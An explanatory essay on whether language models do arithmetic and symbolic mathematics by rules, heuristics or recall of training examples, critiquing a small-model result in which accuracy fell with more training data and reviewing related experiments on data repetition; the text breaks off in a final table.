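# Do language models reason by rules or recall training examples? The evidence, and the effect of data volume

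## What it means to follow a rule and to recall an example

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers disagree about how such models do arithmetic. A model that answers 42+57 with 99 may have carried out a procedure for adding, reproduced an answer from its training data, or pieced one together from similar sums. These methods give the same answer here and differ only on other problems. A procedure for adding also works on numbers that never occurred in training, while recall works only on numbers close to those that did. A high score on familiar problems is therefore a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones, unless one knows how the model produced its answers.

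*Too Big to Think* (2025) gives a small example of this. A transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) correctly solved all the single-digit problems that were missing from its training data, such as 5+7. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers included numbers up to 19, and they concluded that it had learned no general procedure. Someone who saw only the first test could easily have concluded that it had learned one.

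### How training changes a model

The language models discussed here are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time and predict each token from those before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, or in arithmetic a digit or a short run of digits. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. After "42+57=", the network should put nearly all its probability on "99", or, if its tokens are single digits, on "9" at each of the next two steps.

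These probabilities depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers (billions of them in a large model) that it applies to its inputs. Training sets the weights, and Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a guessing game with corrections. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program measures how far off it was. The measure is called the loss:

loss = −log p(correct next token)

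Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.44, and 0.05 when it gives a probability of 0.95. In each update, gradient descent works out which way each weight should move to lower the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. The example leaves behind only small changes in weights that also shape the answers to every other problem, with no separate record of the example itself.

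Developers first pretrain a model by training it to predict enormous amounts of general text. They can then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand sums. Commercial models usually go through more stages, including one in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in mathematics and similar subjects and rewards the correct ones.

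An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Training programs usually take the examples in batches. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a batch as the set of examples used in one training iteration. With 1,000 sums in batches of 100 and one update per batch, an epoch takes ten updates. If an experimenter fixes the update budget, the total number of updates, at 200, the model sees each sum twenty times. With 2,000 sums and the same budget, it sees each one only ten times. Adding data on a fixed budget therefore reduces the practice per example, and it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

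### Test problems like the training data, and unlike it

To find out what a model has learned, experimenters test it on problems they kept out of training. The simplest way is to set aside some of the examples at random. Such a test is in-distribution, because the test problems come from the same source as the training problems. An out-of-distribution test uses problems that differ from the training data in some stated way, such as having longer numbers. In the notation of *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023), the inputs X follow one probability distribution in training, P₀(X), and a different one in the test. For addition, only the distribution of inputs changes, because the correct answer to any given sum is always the same.

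Random splits are a weak test of whether a model has learned a rule. Suppose a model is trained on a random 70 percent of all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A held-out sum such as 42+57 has four immediate neighbours (41+57, 43+57, 42+56 and 42+58), and the chance that all four are also missing from training is 0.3⁴, or under one percent. A model that relies on neighbours will therefore nearly always find one. The problem extends beyond arithmetic. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) lists several studies that found generalisation failures in models with the best scores on random splits. When models are trained on the web, the test questions may also already be in the training text.

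### Retrieval, heuristics and rules

A training instance is one example in the training data, such as a single sum with its answer. Retrieval means answering from traces of particular training instances. These traces are in the model's weights, and the model does not search a database. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) make the same qualification about their term "case-based reasoning" in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. A rule is a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, whether or not it appeared in training.

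Heuristics lie between following a rule and recalling an example. A heuristic is a partial regularity that holds for some inputs and narrows down the answer without determining it. In the earlier example of 42+57, the last digits, 2 and 7, mean that the answer ends in 9, and a number in the forties plus a number in the fifties lies between 90 and 108. Only 99 fits both, so a model with these two heuristics gets the sum right without having stored it and without a method for carrying. For 47+58, the same heuristics leave two candidates, 95 and 105, and the model needs the carry to decide between them. More heuristics can close such gaps, and a large enough set can match a rule over the whole range of the training data but still fail outside it. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2023) trace many weaknesses of language models to learned patterns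 that the models apply too widely or too narrowly, which is roughly what one would expect from heuristics.

Psychologists have debated the same distinction in people. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) separates the two by how a new item is matched to stored knowledge. "If it barks and is furry, it is a dog" is a rule because an animal either meets the condition or doesn't, and no other detail matters. Judging by similarity means calling the animal a dog because the most similar animal in memory was one. This match can be partial, and it compares two equally detailed descriptions. Requiring a strict match to a fully detailed instance gives what Hahn and Chater call a "memory bank", which cannot classify new items. Retrieval in a language model could therefore mean looking up 42+57 itself, or using similar sums such as 42+56 and 43+57. Of these, only using similar sums can produce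 a correct answer to an unseen sum. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum argued that rules and similarity are both special cases of a single Bayesian scheme of learning, which is a reason to treat them as parts of a continuum.

Hahn and Chater distinguish following a rule from behaving in a way that a rule describes. Planets, for example, move as Newton's laws describe without using those laws to determine their motion. Hahn and Chater argued that the usual neural networks of the time neither followed rules nor judged by similarity, because they contained no statement of a rule and stored no past inputs to compare with new ones. Whether a trained transformer contains something that works like a stored key or a represented rule is an empirical question that can only be settled by examining its internals.

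Hu and colleagues instead define the two by behaviour. On their definition, a model reasons from cases if removing certain training examples makes it fail certain test problems, and by rule if the removal makes no real difference. This definition has the advantage of being testable. But Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objected that an earlier proposal defined rule-based processing by one of its consequences, and the objection seems to apply here too. A model with many heuristics might also solve the test problems after the removal. It is safer to treat such results as evidence of how a model reasons than as a definition of reasoning by rule or from cases.

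A model can also do both at once on the same problem. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit sums and gave 5 percent of them random answers in which every digit was wrong, so the model could fit them only by memorising them. It became nearly perfect both on these false sums and on unseen correct ones. The researchers then checked which first digit of the answer each layer favoured. On the memorised false sums, an intermediate layer favoured the true digit about half the time and the false one about 10 percent of the time, while the last layer almost always favoured the false digit. The network was still computing the true sum and then overwriting it. The unseen sums came from the same range as the training sums, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network computed the true sums with a rule or a good set of heuristics.

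Retrieval is appropriate for some tasks. No rule yields the author of a novel, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that memorisation matters most in factual question answering. The source of the information also matters. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that transformers lean towards rules when they generalise from their weights and towards similar examples when they generalise from the prompt. In that paper, following a "rule" means deciding by a few relevant features, which is much simpler than column addition. The question of whether language models retrieve should therefore specify the task.

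### How much a rule has to remember

Following a rule also requires memory. A table of whole sums for the numbers from 0 to 99 needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, or 5,050 if 42+57 and 57+42 share one. Column addition needs 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, covering every combination of two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1. Each case gives a digit to write and a carry to pass on. For 42+57, the units column is 2+7 with no incoming carry, which gives 9 and a carry of 0. The tens column is then 4+5 with no incoming carry, which also gives 9. For numbers of up to n digits, the table of whole sums grows to 10²ⁿ entries, which is ten billion when n is 5, while column addition still needs the same 200 cases.

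Hu and colleagues call these memorised pieces "unit rules". If a model has only memorised sums, its unit rules are the sums themselves. They say a model reasons by rule if the set of unit rules it needs is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it. For example, if sums of two numbers below 100 are drawn at random, it takes about 1,150 draws on average to see all 200 column cases, and about 98,000 to see all 10,000 whole sums.

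This criterion is less clear-cut for short numbers, though, because a training set can contain all ten thousand sums of two numbers below 100. In that range, the criterion depends entirely on what counts as "easily", and the contrast becomes stark only as numbers get longer. A model can also learn all 200 cases without having the rule. It might learn one list of cases for the units column and a separate list for the tens, and then have nothing for the hundreds. The 200 cases cover every length only if the model treats all columns alike and passes the carry along. Autoregressive models face an extra obstacle because they normally write the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on a carry that starts in the units column.

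### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses differ in what should happen when an experimenter changes the problem or the training data.

| Change | Retrieval | Heuristics | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples leave the training set | Accuracy falls, most in the middle of the gap | Accuracy falls where a regularity loses its support | No fall, if the remaining examples cover the unit rules |
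| The numbers are rare in the training data | Lower accuracy | Somewhat lower accuracy | Same accuracy |
| New symbols replace the digits | Failure, unless the stored traces are abstract | Mostly failure | Success, if the model can link the new symbols to the rule |
| The numbers grow longer | Failure | Some digits right, seldom all | Success, apart from slips |
| The training set grows | Rise; possibly a fall, if similar traces interfere | Rise, then a plateau | Rise until the examples cover the unit rules, then no change |

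Longer numbers make the cleanest test, at least when the model succeeds. Hahn and Chater came to the same view of experiments on people: correct answers well outside the training range are strong evidence against similarity, because the nearest stored example has the wrong answer. They are weaker evidence for a rule, since even a one-layer network can continue a straight line without representing anything of the kind. Failure is harder to read. A model that gets each column right 99 percent of the time will get about 90 percent of ten-column sums right and only about 61 percent of fifty-column sums, and people who know how to add drop carries too. Finite success does not pin down the rule either, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. "Add, but answer 5 if either number exceeds 99" fits all 10,000 sums in the table. (The philosopher Saul Kripke made a puzzle of this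 sort famous.)

Removing similar examples, as Hu and colleagues did, works only if the experimenter has the right definition of "similar". Hahn and Chater point out that nearly all of a similarity theory's predictions depend on that definition. For example, 42+57 could count as similar to 43+57, which is close in value, or to 42+75, which looks like it on the page. An experimenter who removes the wrong neighbours will fail to detect retrieval. An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake and remove part of the rule. If every sum of a number in the sixties and a number in the seventies is removed, in either order, then two-digit training data no longer contains the case of 6+7 plus a carry, and a model that adds by columns would fail as well.

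Lower accuracy on rare numbers suggests that a model is recalling examples, since column addition works the same however often a number has come up. But if 857 is a single token, the model has to learn which digits it contains, and it may learn this badly for rare numbers. It could then follow the rule correctly and still give a wrong answer because it started from the wrong digits.

Of the changes to the problem itself, replacing its symbols is the least useful for distinguishing rule use from recall. In the experiments that Hahn and Chater review, people memorised letter strings built on a hidden grammar. They could then tell, slightly better than chance, which strings in a different set of letters obeyed it. Others pointed out that memory could explain this result, which had seemed to prove that people used rules, because XYYX resembles a remembered pattern such as ABBA. A model may also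 have a correct rule that is tied to the digits 0 to 9, so failure on new symbols doesn't show that it relies on recall.

Adding training examples hardly separates the hypotheses if accuracy rises, because all three predict a rise. A fall in accuracy can also be ambiguous. In 2025, a group in Manchester treated a fall as evidence that could help separate the hypotheses, after a small model did worse with more than 2,000 examples per operation. Interference between similar stored traces could produce such a fall, but so could a fixed number of training updates, since each added example leaves fewer updates for the rest, whether the model is learning a rule or a table.

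## A small model that got worse with more than 2,000 examples per operation

The Manchester result comes from a side experiment in *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main aim was to give each kind of reasoning step, such as differentiation, its own region in a small internal space that steers a language model. The group also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters (weights), on symbolic mathematics problems covering seven operations, and varied the number of training examples for each operation. Accuracy fell once each operation had more than 2,000 examples. The group took this as a sign that autoregressive models do not reason by rules and instead tend towards "retrieving memorised training instances embedded in their parameters".

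Zhang and colleagues report the experiment in one paragraph and a bar chart. In the paragraph, they call the decline "noticeable" but give no percentages. In the abstract, they claim only that more examples stop helping beyond some point. Almost any learner levels off eventually, so only a decline needs a special explanation. The version of *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs* in the AAAI-26 proceedings omits the finding from its abstract but still reports the decline in the body. Zhang (2026) repeats the decline in a doctoral thesis, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*.

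### Seven operations on symbolic expressions

Each training example consists of an operation, an expression and the result. One differentiation example has the expression log(s/W), with s as the variable, and the result 1/s. The model trains on all three as one string of text. In the test, it receives the operation and the expression and has to generate the result.

A model could get 1/s, the derivative of log(s/W) with respect to s, by rule, by retrieval or by heuristic. To use rules, it would split log(s/W) into log s − log W, treat log W as a constant and differentiate log s. To use retrieval, it might start from a stored example such as log(t/K), whose derivative is 1/t, and swap the letters. It might also apply the heuristic that the logarithm of a fraction with the variable on top has a derivative of one over the variable, which works here but fails for log(s²/W), whose derivative is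 2/s.

*A Symbolic Framework for Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning and Generalisation with Transformers* (Meadows, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) describes the generator on which these problems are based. It builds expressions by applying random operators to letters, then computes the results with the algebra program SymPy. Meadows and colleagues used 18 operators and asked models to judge whether a derivation was coherent. Zhang's group kept seven operations and asked for the result itself, which is harder to guess. The generator uses 48 symbols (upper-case and lower-case English letters without i, e, d and O), so log(s/W) alone has 48 × 47 = 2,256 versions with different letters. A randomly drawn test problem can therefore easily be nearly identical to one in the training set.

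The dataset has 28,000 examples, or 4,000 per operation if they are divided equally. In that case, the model's performance fell as the training data grew from 2,000 to at most 4,000 examples per operation, and that maximum is lower if the 28,000 include the test problems. Training ran for at most ten epochs with a learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each update) of 0.00003.

After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 38.0 percent of the in-distribution test problems. The other small models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned solved far fewer: 11.7 percent for Qwen2-0.5B, 2.6 percent for a trimmed Llama 3 and 1.7 percent for GPT-2 medium. The two Qwen models are the same size and differ mainly in their pretraining, yet their scores differ threefold, so a threshold found in one of them is weak evidence about autoregressive models in general.

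The scoring may also matter. In another chapter of the thesis, Zhang scores mathematical expressions by exact match. If accuracy here also means exact match, a model gets no credit for a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

### How stored examples could interfere

For the claim about retrieval, Zhang's group cites Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), who in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* treat the transformer as an associative memory, a store that returns a value when given a key. Their everyday example is a visitor to Paris who later hears the city's name (the key) and thinks of the Eiffel Tower (the value). In the mathematical version, keys and values are vectors, or lists of numbers. The simplest store multiplies each value by its key and adds up the results:

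S = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Here vᵢ is the i-th value, kᵢ is its key, and S is a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. To recall a value, one multiplies S by its key:

S kᵢ = vᵢ(kᵢ·kᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(kⱼ·kᵢ)

The dot product kⱼ·kᵢ measures how similar two keys are. If every key has length one, the first term is exactly the right value. The second term, called cross-talk, is the sum of every other value in the store, each weighted by how similar its key is to the one in use. Cross-talk vanishes only if all the keys are at right angles to each other, and a space of d dimensions can contain at most d such keys.

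For random keys, the squared dot product of two keys averages 1/d. With N stored pairs, the other N − 1 pairs all contribute cross-talk, so its squared length is about N/d times that of the right value. If d = 1,000 and N = 100, the ratio is 0.1. The cross-talk is then about a third as long as the right value (√0.1 ≈ 0.32), and the result still points mostly in the right direction. With N = 1,000, the ratio is 1, and the cross-talk is as long as the right value.

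This gets worse when the keys are mathematical problems instead of random ones, because thousands of differentiation problems look much alike. If the typical dot product between two keys were 0.3, each extra pair would add 0.09 to the ratio instead of 0.001, and about a dozen pairs would bring it to 1.

The analysis also suggests where in the network such interference would happen. In each transformer layer, attention combines information from the tokens so far, and the feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position. Zhong and colleagues describe attention as a short-term memory that holds only the current text, and the feed-forward part as a long-term memory of the training data. They calculate that attention suppresses cross-talk very strongly, while the feed-forward part only halves it, to N/2d. So if a model does keep traces of its training examples, they are in the part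 that suppresses cross-talk less. Adding more similar examples could then make each one harder to recall, and accuracy would fall beyond some number of examples, as it did in Manchester.

This explanation is coherent, but Zhong and colleagues offer it as theory, in what they call a blog-style piece. They do not measure retrieval in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and several steps between their formula and the bar chart are missing.

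N counts stored pairs, and in their description of the feed-forward part, the number of pairs equals the number of rows in a weight matrix, which is fixed when the designers choose the model's size. Extra training examples change what the rows contain but don't add more rows. Gradient descent also changes the weights in response to errors rather than simply adding up examples as the formula for S does, so it can remove much of the cross-talk that a plain sum would leave. If there are at most d keys and none is a linear combination of the others, some matrix returns every value exactly.

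Recall also doesn't have to be exact. If the model only has to pick the right value from those stored, it would still succeed nearly every time with 1,000 random pairs in 1,000 dimensions. The cross-talk spreads over all the dimensions, so very little of it points towards any particular wrong value.

More importantly, cross-talk can help. With s as the variable, log(s/W) and log(s/K) have similar keys and the same derivative, 1/s, so each problem reinforces the other. Cross-talk hurts when problems look alike but have different answers. For example, the derivative of log(s/W) is −1/W if the variable is W instead of s. Whether more data raises or lowers accuracy in such a memory depends on the balance between these two kinds of similar problems, which nobody has measured for this dataset.

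A second measurement in the same case study is only loosely relevant. Zhang and colleagues compared the directions in which different training examples push the weights. Examples of the same operation pushed in more similar directions in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers. Learning one differentiation problem therefore changes the answers to others, which fits a shared method for the operation at least as well as a separate trace for each problem. It also fits interference between traces, which can happen only if they use the same weights.

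### Storage, chance and training settings

A lack of storage capacity probably doesn't explain why the model got worse. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated from training on random strings that transformers can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which comes to 1.8 billion bits for half a billion parameters. At eight bits per character, 28,000 training examples of 100 characters each take about 22 million bits, or 1.2 percent of that capacity. If every input and every output were 250 characters long, the limit that Meadows and colleagues set for their equations, the examples would take about 6 percent. Compression would reduce both figures.

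The comparison makes it implausible that the model simply ran out of space between 2,000 and 4,000 examples per operation. It is a rough comparison, because pretraining has already filled much of the model's capacity and fine-tuning has to overwrite some of it. It also doesn't rule out interference, since similar keys can disturb each other even in a store with plenty of room.

Chance is harder to dismiss. Nearly all the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report for the mathematical task are whole multiples of 1/700: 38.0 percent is 266/700, for example, and 11.7 percent is 82/700. This suggests about 700 test problems, perhaps 100 for each operation. At an accuracy of 38 percent, the standard error is then

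√(0.38 × 0.62 / 700) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. For the difference between two such accuracies it is about 2.6 points, so a fall of less than roughly five points could easily be luck. (The comparison is somewhat sharper if both models answer the same problems.) A fall of ten points would be well outside this range. For a single operation with 100 problems, the standard error is nearly five points, which makes it hard to tell whether all seven operations declined or one of them collapsed.

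These figures account only for chance variation in which problems are in the test. Two training runs on the same data also produce different models if, for example, the examples come in a different order. Zhang and colleagues report one value per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. Some of their other results suggest that training was sensitive to its settings. On syllogisms (arguments of the form "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C"), one variant of their system scored 85 percent when a training setting was 0.5 and zero when it was 1.0. If the models in the bar chart were nearly as sensitive, a single run at each data size would be weak evidence of how data size affects performance.

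Too little training is not an obvious explanation, because the limit was on epochs rather than updates, so larger datasets allowed more updates. With a batch size of 32, for example, ten epochs take about 4,400 updates for 14,000 examples and 8,750 for 28,000, and the model sees each example ten times in both cases.

That reasoning has two weak points. Zhang and colleagues set a maximum of ten epochs but do not state what would end a run earlier. A rule that stops training when the loss on a separate set of problems no longer improves might have cut the larger runs short. They also do not describe the learning-rate schedule. If it shrank the updates to almost nothing after a set number of steps, the models trained on larger sets would have had less effective training after all.

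The model may also have got worse because it was trained too much. Each update moves the weights further from their pretrained values, and the gap between the two Qwen models suggests that much of the ability came from pretraining. Longer fine-tuning could reduce that ability, and the resulting drop would be unrelated to whether the model retrieves examples.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger sample may add variability or complexity and so disrupt the consistency of each operation. This could well be right, but it depends on how they chose the examples. A random sample of 4,000 problems contains more distinct forms than a random sample of 2,000, but its problems are no harder on average. If the smaller sets held the shorter expressions, or if the test problems changed along with the training set, then the task changed with the amount of training data, and the bars are not comparable.

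### Adding a rule vector to the attention query

Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving the model an explicit representation of the rule can help. Their system is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses information into a short vector and generates text from it. In training, a keyword search called BM25 finds 12 worked examples that resemble the current problem. An added encoder network turns each example into a vector and averages the vectors. A second encoder learns to produce a matching vector of 32 numbers, z, from the problem alone, and a classifier trains it to make the operation recognisable from z.

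The best results came from adding z to the attention query. Attention compares a query with a set of keys and returns a mixture of the corresponding values, with larger shares for closer matches. With the extra vector it becomes

softmax((Q + z)Kᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and softmax turns the match scores into shares that add up to one. Accuracy on the in-distribution problems rose from 38.0 to 66.4 percent, far more than sampling error could explain.

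The source of the gain is less clear. The table shows the percentage of problems each variant solved. The variants in the two middle columns have no trained second encoder and differ only in whether the 12 examples were random or similar to the problem. The last two columns add that encoder and the classifier, at two strengths.

| Where the vector enters | Random examples | Similar examples | Classifier at 1.0 | Classifier at 0.5 |
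|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to keys and values | 6.1 | 52.9 | 21.3 | 28.1 |
| Appended to keys and values | 23.7 | 41.9 | 23.0 | 48.6 |
| Added to the query | 30.2 | 38.9 | 50.6 | 66.4 |

Similar examples give higher accuracy than random ones in every row, in one case by more than 46 points. Zhang and colleagues write in the conference version that retrieving problems of similar structure can help by reinforcing pattern recognition. Part of the remedy for the model's supposed reliance on retrieval is therefore better retrieval. The classifier, which supplies the information about the rule, has mixed effects. When the vector is added to the query, accuracy rises with the classifier and the second encoder introduced together, but when it is added to the keys and values, accuracy drops by more than 20 points. In all three rows the stronger classifier does worse than the weaker one, although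 it separates the operations more cleanly inside the encoder.

The plain model already gets the name of the operation in its input, so a vector that identifies the operation adds no new information. The improvement may come from having the same information in a more usable form, or just from the extra networks. The case study varies the number of examples only for the plain model, so it doesn't show whether the vector prevents the decline.

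The test with new variables is more informative. Differentiation works the same way whatever the letters are, so a model that had gained a general rule should do better on expressions with unfamiliar letters. Adding the vector to the query did not improve accuracy on this out-of-distribution test. The plain model and the model with the vector both solved 13 of about 700 problems (1.85 percent), and the best variant solved 15.

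This result is better evidence of memorisation than the bar chart. It still isn't proof, since a model may be able to differentiate yet be bad at copying symbols absent from its fine-tuning data. Meadows and colleagues found much smaller losses when they replaced English letters with Greek ones. On two-step derivations, the average accuracy of their fine-tuned models fell from 88.6 to 80.7 percent, and that of GPT-4, prompted with a few examples rather than fine-tuned, fell from 88.0 to 87.5 percent. But the models only had to judge whether a derivation was correct, and guessing would have got half the answers right. To separate a faulty method from faulty copying, one could check whether the wrong answers become right once the letters are corrected.

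The word "rule" adds to the confusion because Zhang and colleagues use it to mean a memorised input-output pattern. They state that their work is mainly about memorisation, not generalisation. By their definition, a system can encode rules very well and still fail on new variables, as theirs does. Their contrast between "rule-based reasoning" and retrieval is therefore partly between two kinds of memorised material: patterns that cover a whole operation and traces of single examples.

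### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The first step should be to repeat the experiment, since the decline may not recur and would then need no explanation. This would be fairly easy because the model is small, the group trained on two graphics cards, and Zhang has put the code and data online. Each training set should contain all the smaller ones, and every model should be tested on the same problems, with several runs at each training-set size.

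If the decline persists, the next check is accuracy on the training examples. Interference makes stored material harder to recall, so it should lower that accuracy too. A model that still answers its training questions perfectly but does worse on new ones has a different problem, such as overfitting.

One could test whether the extra updates cause the drop in accuracy by training on 2,000 examples per operation and showing each one twice per epoch. This takes as many updates as 4,000 different examples but adds no new traces. If accuracy falls just as far, interference from added examples cannot be the reason. Repetition has effects of its own, so a third run with 4,000 different examples and half the epochs would be a useful check.

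The most informative experiment would vary the kind of example added. One training set could gain 2,000 problems that look like the test problems but have different answers, such as log(s/W) with W as the variable, and another could gain 2,000 unrelated problems of more varied form. The similar problems should do more harm if interference caused the decline, and the unrelated ones should if the cause was greater variability, as the group proposed. A model that differentiates by rule should handle both.

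Another check would be to test wider models. In the simple associative memory, cross-talk shrinks as d grows, so the threshold of 2,000 examples per operation should rise. But a wider model usually has more capacity in other respects too, so a higher threshold alone would not show that interference was the cause.

Even clear evidence of interference would not settle the larger claim, because heuristics that share the same weights can also interfere with each other. Removing particular training examples, as Hu and colleagues did, tests that claim more directly.

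## Other experiments in which more training data lowered accuracy

Like the Manchester group's small model, several other models have done worse with more training data. These cases are more thoroughly documented and show that accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to retrieval. Interpreting such a fall requires knowing what the experimenters held constant when they added data.

Experimenters comparing training sets of different sizes can give every model the same number of updates, so that a model with a larger set trains on each example fewer times. They can also give every model the same number of epochs, so that a larger set means more updates. A third option is to train each model to convergence, until it fits its training set as well as it can. The decline at 2,000 examples per operation came from a comparison with a fixed limit on epochs. The most dramatic results in other experiments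 come from fixed updates or training to convergence.

### Small sets repeated many times

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, trained small transformers from scratch on three mathematical problems. A program generated the examples, so they could make the training set as large as they liked. In one problem, the model multiplies two whole numbers up to a million and gives the remainder after division by 67. For 42 and 57, the product is 2,394 and the answer is 49. Every model trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats, so in a larger training set each example was repeated fewer times.

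| Different examples | Times the model saw each | Average accuracy | Models reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | about 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The models with unlimited data always answered 0, which is right about 3 percent of the time. Those with 10 million examples or fewer overfitted, meaning they kept improving on the training examples while getting worse on new ones. Only models with training sets between these sizes succeeded. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 models with 100 million different examples also reached 99 percent. By then they had seen each example 20 times, about as often as the successful models with smaller sets. Training on 600 million examples,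 counting repeats, had been too short for the larger set.

The successful models were probably not copying answers from similar examples. 50 million examples cover one in 20,000 of the trillion possible pairs of numbers. The closest training pair to a new problem is typically about 70 units away, and changing one number by even 1 changes the answer. For example, 42 × 57 leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 67, while 43 × 57 leaves 39. A model with 99 percent accuracy on new pairs must have found something like the remainders of the two numbers. It could then have memorised the answers for all 67 × 67 = 4,489 pairs of remainders, so it may still have relied on memory, but not of particular training problems.

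Models trained to compute greatest common divisors also did worse with more distinct training examples. Each model's score was the number of greatest common divisors from 1 to 100 that it predicted correctly. After about a billion training examples, models with 25 million distinct examples scored 62 on average, those with 100 million scored 37, and those trained only on fresh examples scored 27. The best number of distinct examples depended on the length of training. After 30 million training examples, the models with 1 million and 5 million distinct examples scored 20, while the rest scored 13. A threshold measured at one training length may therefore not hold at another.

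The third problem was computing the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that describe how it stretches space) to within 5 percent. In earlier work, 10 × 10 matrices had required eight-layer transformers. Four-layer models learned nothing when no example was repeated, but three of the five trained on 50 million matrices, each seen ten times, reached 99 percent accuracy.

Charton and Kempe also trained ten models on the same 200,000 5 × 5 matrices, varying only the random starting weights. Four learned the task almost completely, while the other six stayed at about 2 percent accuracy. This is another reason to doubt results from single runs like those in Manchester.

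### Repeating only part of the data

A large training set did no harm if some of its examples were repeated often. Charton and Kempe describe a method called two-set training, in which the program picks a small random subset and draws from it with a fixed probability, taking the rest of each batch from the remaining data. In one run on greatest common divisors, 50,000 of the 100 million examples made up a quarter of the training. Each of the 50,000 appeared about 3,000 times over 600 million training examples, and each of the others appeared 4.5 times. The average score was 69, higher than any model trained on a single set had reached, even with a billion training examples.

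Modular multiplication gave a similar result. Of 26 models trained on 2.5 million examples shown 60 times each, mixed with a stream of fresh examples, 15 reached 99 percent accuracy. None of the 30 models trained only on fresh examples did.

This is hard to explain by interference between stored examples. All 100 million examples were still in the training set, and the model saw most of them nearly as often as before. If large numbers of similar examples had been interfering with each other, repeating a few should not have fixed the problem.

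Charton and Kempe don't know why repetition helps. Choosing easier or more unusual examples for the small set brought little or no improvement over a random choice. Mixing was essential, though: when each batch came entirely from one set or the other, the score on greatest common divisors never rose above 15. (They distinguish their result from grokking, which involves a long delay between fitting the training set and generalising.)

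### Worked solutions and memorisation

Repetition can also help much larger, pretrained models. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on worked solutions with long chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. They trained a separate model for each combination of training set size, from 200 to 51,200 solutions, and number of epochs, from 1 to 256. The table shows runs with 51,200 updates. Accuracy is the average over two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

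| Epochs | Solutions | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicted correctly | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

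Olmo3-7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, scored 12 to 26 points higher on each benchmark after training for 128 epochs on 400 solutions than after one epoch on 51,200. Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen the learning rate that worked best for the largest set, so the settings, if anything, favoured that set.

Accuracy on new problems rose as the models memorised the training set, and stopped rising at about the point where they could predict nearly every token of its solutions. Further repetition made no difference to Olmo3-7B but hurt the two Qwen models, especially the smaller one. While accuracy was rising, the models were overfitting by the usual measure, since their loss on unseen worked solutions was also rising. But the 400 memorised solutions contain few answers that would be useful in a new competition, so it seems unlikely that the models were retrieving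 answers from them.

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already had from pretraining. Another of their experiments fits this idea: Olmo3-7B did about as well when trained only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer as when trained on correct ones. After 16 epochs, it scored 40.0 percent on AIME 2024 with the wrong solutions and 37.3 percent with the correct ones. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have compensated for their errors. Even so, a model that was reproducing stored answers should have lost more accuracy.

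Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning may really be an improvement in finishing. Kopiczko and colleagues cut answers off at 30,000 tokens, and a model that hasn't finished by then gets no credit. After one epoch on 51,200 solutions, Olmo3-7B finished only 24 percent of its answers. After 32 epochs on 1,600, it finished about 89 percent. On GPQA, they also counted how many of the finished answers were right:

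| Epochs | Finished answers | Right, among all answers | Right, among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

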